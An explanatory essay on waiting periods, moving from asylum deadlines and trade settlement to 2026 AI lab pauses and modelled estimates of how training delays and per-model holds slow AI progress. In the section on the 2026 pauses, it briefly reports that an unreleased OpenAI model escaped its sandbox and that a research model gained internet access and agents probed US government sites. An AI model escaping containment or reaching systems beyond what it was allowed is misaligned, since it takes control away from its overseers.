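Other waits give people time to understand a decision and respond to it. AILA, a group of American immigration lawyers, objects to a short timetable for asylum cases in *fast tracking asylum at the border will undermine due process*. It estimates that representing someone in immigration court takes 40 to 80 hours, about 35 of them spent talking with the client. If agents did everything else instantly, the labor would shrink by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.3. If a government shortened the deadline because agents could draft the documents in minutes, lawyers would have too little time for those conversations. AILA campaigns against short deadlines, so its estimate may be too high.

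Whether a waiting period can be safely shortened also depends on who has agents. The ten-day wait before a European public body signs a contract lets losing bidders check the decision and object. If every bidder had an agent that could do this in an hour, most of the wait would be unnecessary, but if only large companies had one, a shorter wait would mainly hurt small ones. When an agent makes the decision rather than helping someone prepare for it, removing the delay may also remove the only chance for a second person to disagree.

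### Waits left over from habit

Investors in American shares used to wait five business days for a trade to settle, partly because paper certificates had to change hands. Regulators cut the wait to three days in 1995, two in 2017 and one in 2024, long after most of the paper had gone.

Past records can help show whether a wait is still useful. Suppose a company has held 500 releases for seven days each, and every fault found during those holds appeared within the first two days. The company could then be about 95% confident that a two-day hold would miss faults in fewer than 0.6% of releases. That risk may be acceptable for a photo app but not for a pacemaker. Old records are also less reliable if agents now write the code, because agents' mistakes may take longer to appear than people's did.

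### The pauses of 2026

AI companies deliberately paused work several times in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from late September until October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

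OpenAI did not set an end date for the pause. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI reviews each model before staff can use it widely and again before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation, but says it is still working toward that.

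In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long main stage of a training run. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

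Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, from all frontier companies for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. A government agency could extend that wait.

OpenAI's pause stopped the training and evaluation of its strongest models, Anthropic's delay postpones one training run, and the 14-day hold blocks one use of a finished model. How much each measure slows AI progress depends on what researchers can still do while it lasts.

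### Why six weeks may cost only a few days

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Model to estimate that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

The estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep looking for better algorithms, running experiments and improving existing models, and the January run can use whatever they find. The main loss is that the next model starts helping with research later than it would have. A simplified calculation, much cruder than the AI Futures Model, shows how small that loss can be. Suppose research would run at speed s₂ with the new model but runs at speed s₁ without it. If the model arrives W days late, then:

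time lost = W × (1 − s₁/s₂)

Getting the new model 42 days late would set research back by two to three days if the model made research 5% to 8% faster, by 3.8 days if it made research 10% faster, and by 21 days if it doubled the speed of research.

Better algorithms can also offset part of the delay. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, six weeks of research lets a company train the same model with about 12% less computation. A 90-day run would then take 79 days, so the model would be finished 31 days late instead of 42.

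In the AI Futures Project's model, the critical path to dangerous capabilities consists mostly of research, so starting the pretraining run six weeks later would delay those capabilities very little. Stopping all research for six weeks would delay them by about six weeks. This helps explain why Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

However, if the next important abilities appear only in a larger pretrained model, a six-week delay could set progress back by most of six weeks. Some evidence suggests that pretraining matters a lot at the moment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of pretraining results. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the graph as showing remarkable acceleration over the past year or so.

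Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a product released six weeks late can lose customers to a rival even if research has barely slowed.

A wait that barely slows progress can still be useful if its purpose is to fix something. Anthropic gets six more weeks to secure its weights before the run begins, and by Lifland's estimate loses only a few days of progress. By the same estimate, the wait does little to help governments prepare, because it gives them only those few extra days.

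### Holding back every model

A short hold slows progress more if it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on three milestones. The first two columns of results are Lifland's medians, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock.

| Hold on each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
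|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day hold) |

The simplified formula may explain why the total delay can exceed the length of a single hold. If each new model makes research 10% faster, a 60-day hold adds 5.5 days of delay per model. After 22 such models, research is about eight times as fast and the holds have added 120 days of delay in total. With 14-day holds, the total is 28 days.

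Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day hold delays progress by much less than that, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the hold, delaying progress by a year would require holding each model for almost six months. The hold would probably need to be longer, since a 60-day hold adds less delay per day than a 14-day hold. The AI Futures Project has suggested using only models trained at least nine months earlier.

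All these figures come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. Lifland also warns that the uncertainty is large.

### Working around the wait

Lifland's figures for the 60-to-90-day hold assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. If the rule covered only large jumps in capability, a company could make many small ones and never wait. annawang's version prevents this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements add up.

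A company could also start the hold 60 days before the end of training by testing the version it has then, so that the hold can be over on the day the model is finished. This saves time in the same way as ordering parts during an experiment. It loses little information if the early version behaves like the final one, but some problems may appear only late in training.

Rules that block training during testing would also give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate during the wait, so the next run could bring a larger jump in capability. annawang would therefore let a company train the next version while it tests the current one. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen and colleagues support this but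 prefer other measures. As Pachocki acknowledges, such limits would not cover advances outside pretraining, so work on those advances could continue, as it has during Anthropic's delay.

### Waiting while competitors continue

Competitors can also cancel out part of a wait. If one company slows down alone and the others continue at the same pace, the first model with a given capability is delayed by at most:

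the smaller of (the delay at the leading company) and (its lead over the next company)

If a company with a two-month lead falls three months behind its own schedule, the capability arrives only two months later, because a rival will have it by then. This matters little for a delay of a few days. A four-month delay could be longer than a company's whole lead, which is a practical reason to want a law that applies to everyone.

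In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticizes Amodei for not adopting the longer hold without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He calculates that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, the 14-day hold would delay that loss by at most 84 days. This assumes no progress during each hold, so the real delay would be smaller.

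More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. But President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", citing its lead over China.

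Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he thinks this leaves room for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than the American lead, so the countries would probably need an agreement. The lead looks long enough for the 60-to-90-day hold, which would use up two to five months of it by the AI Futures Project's figures.
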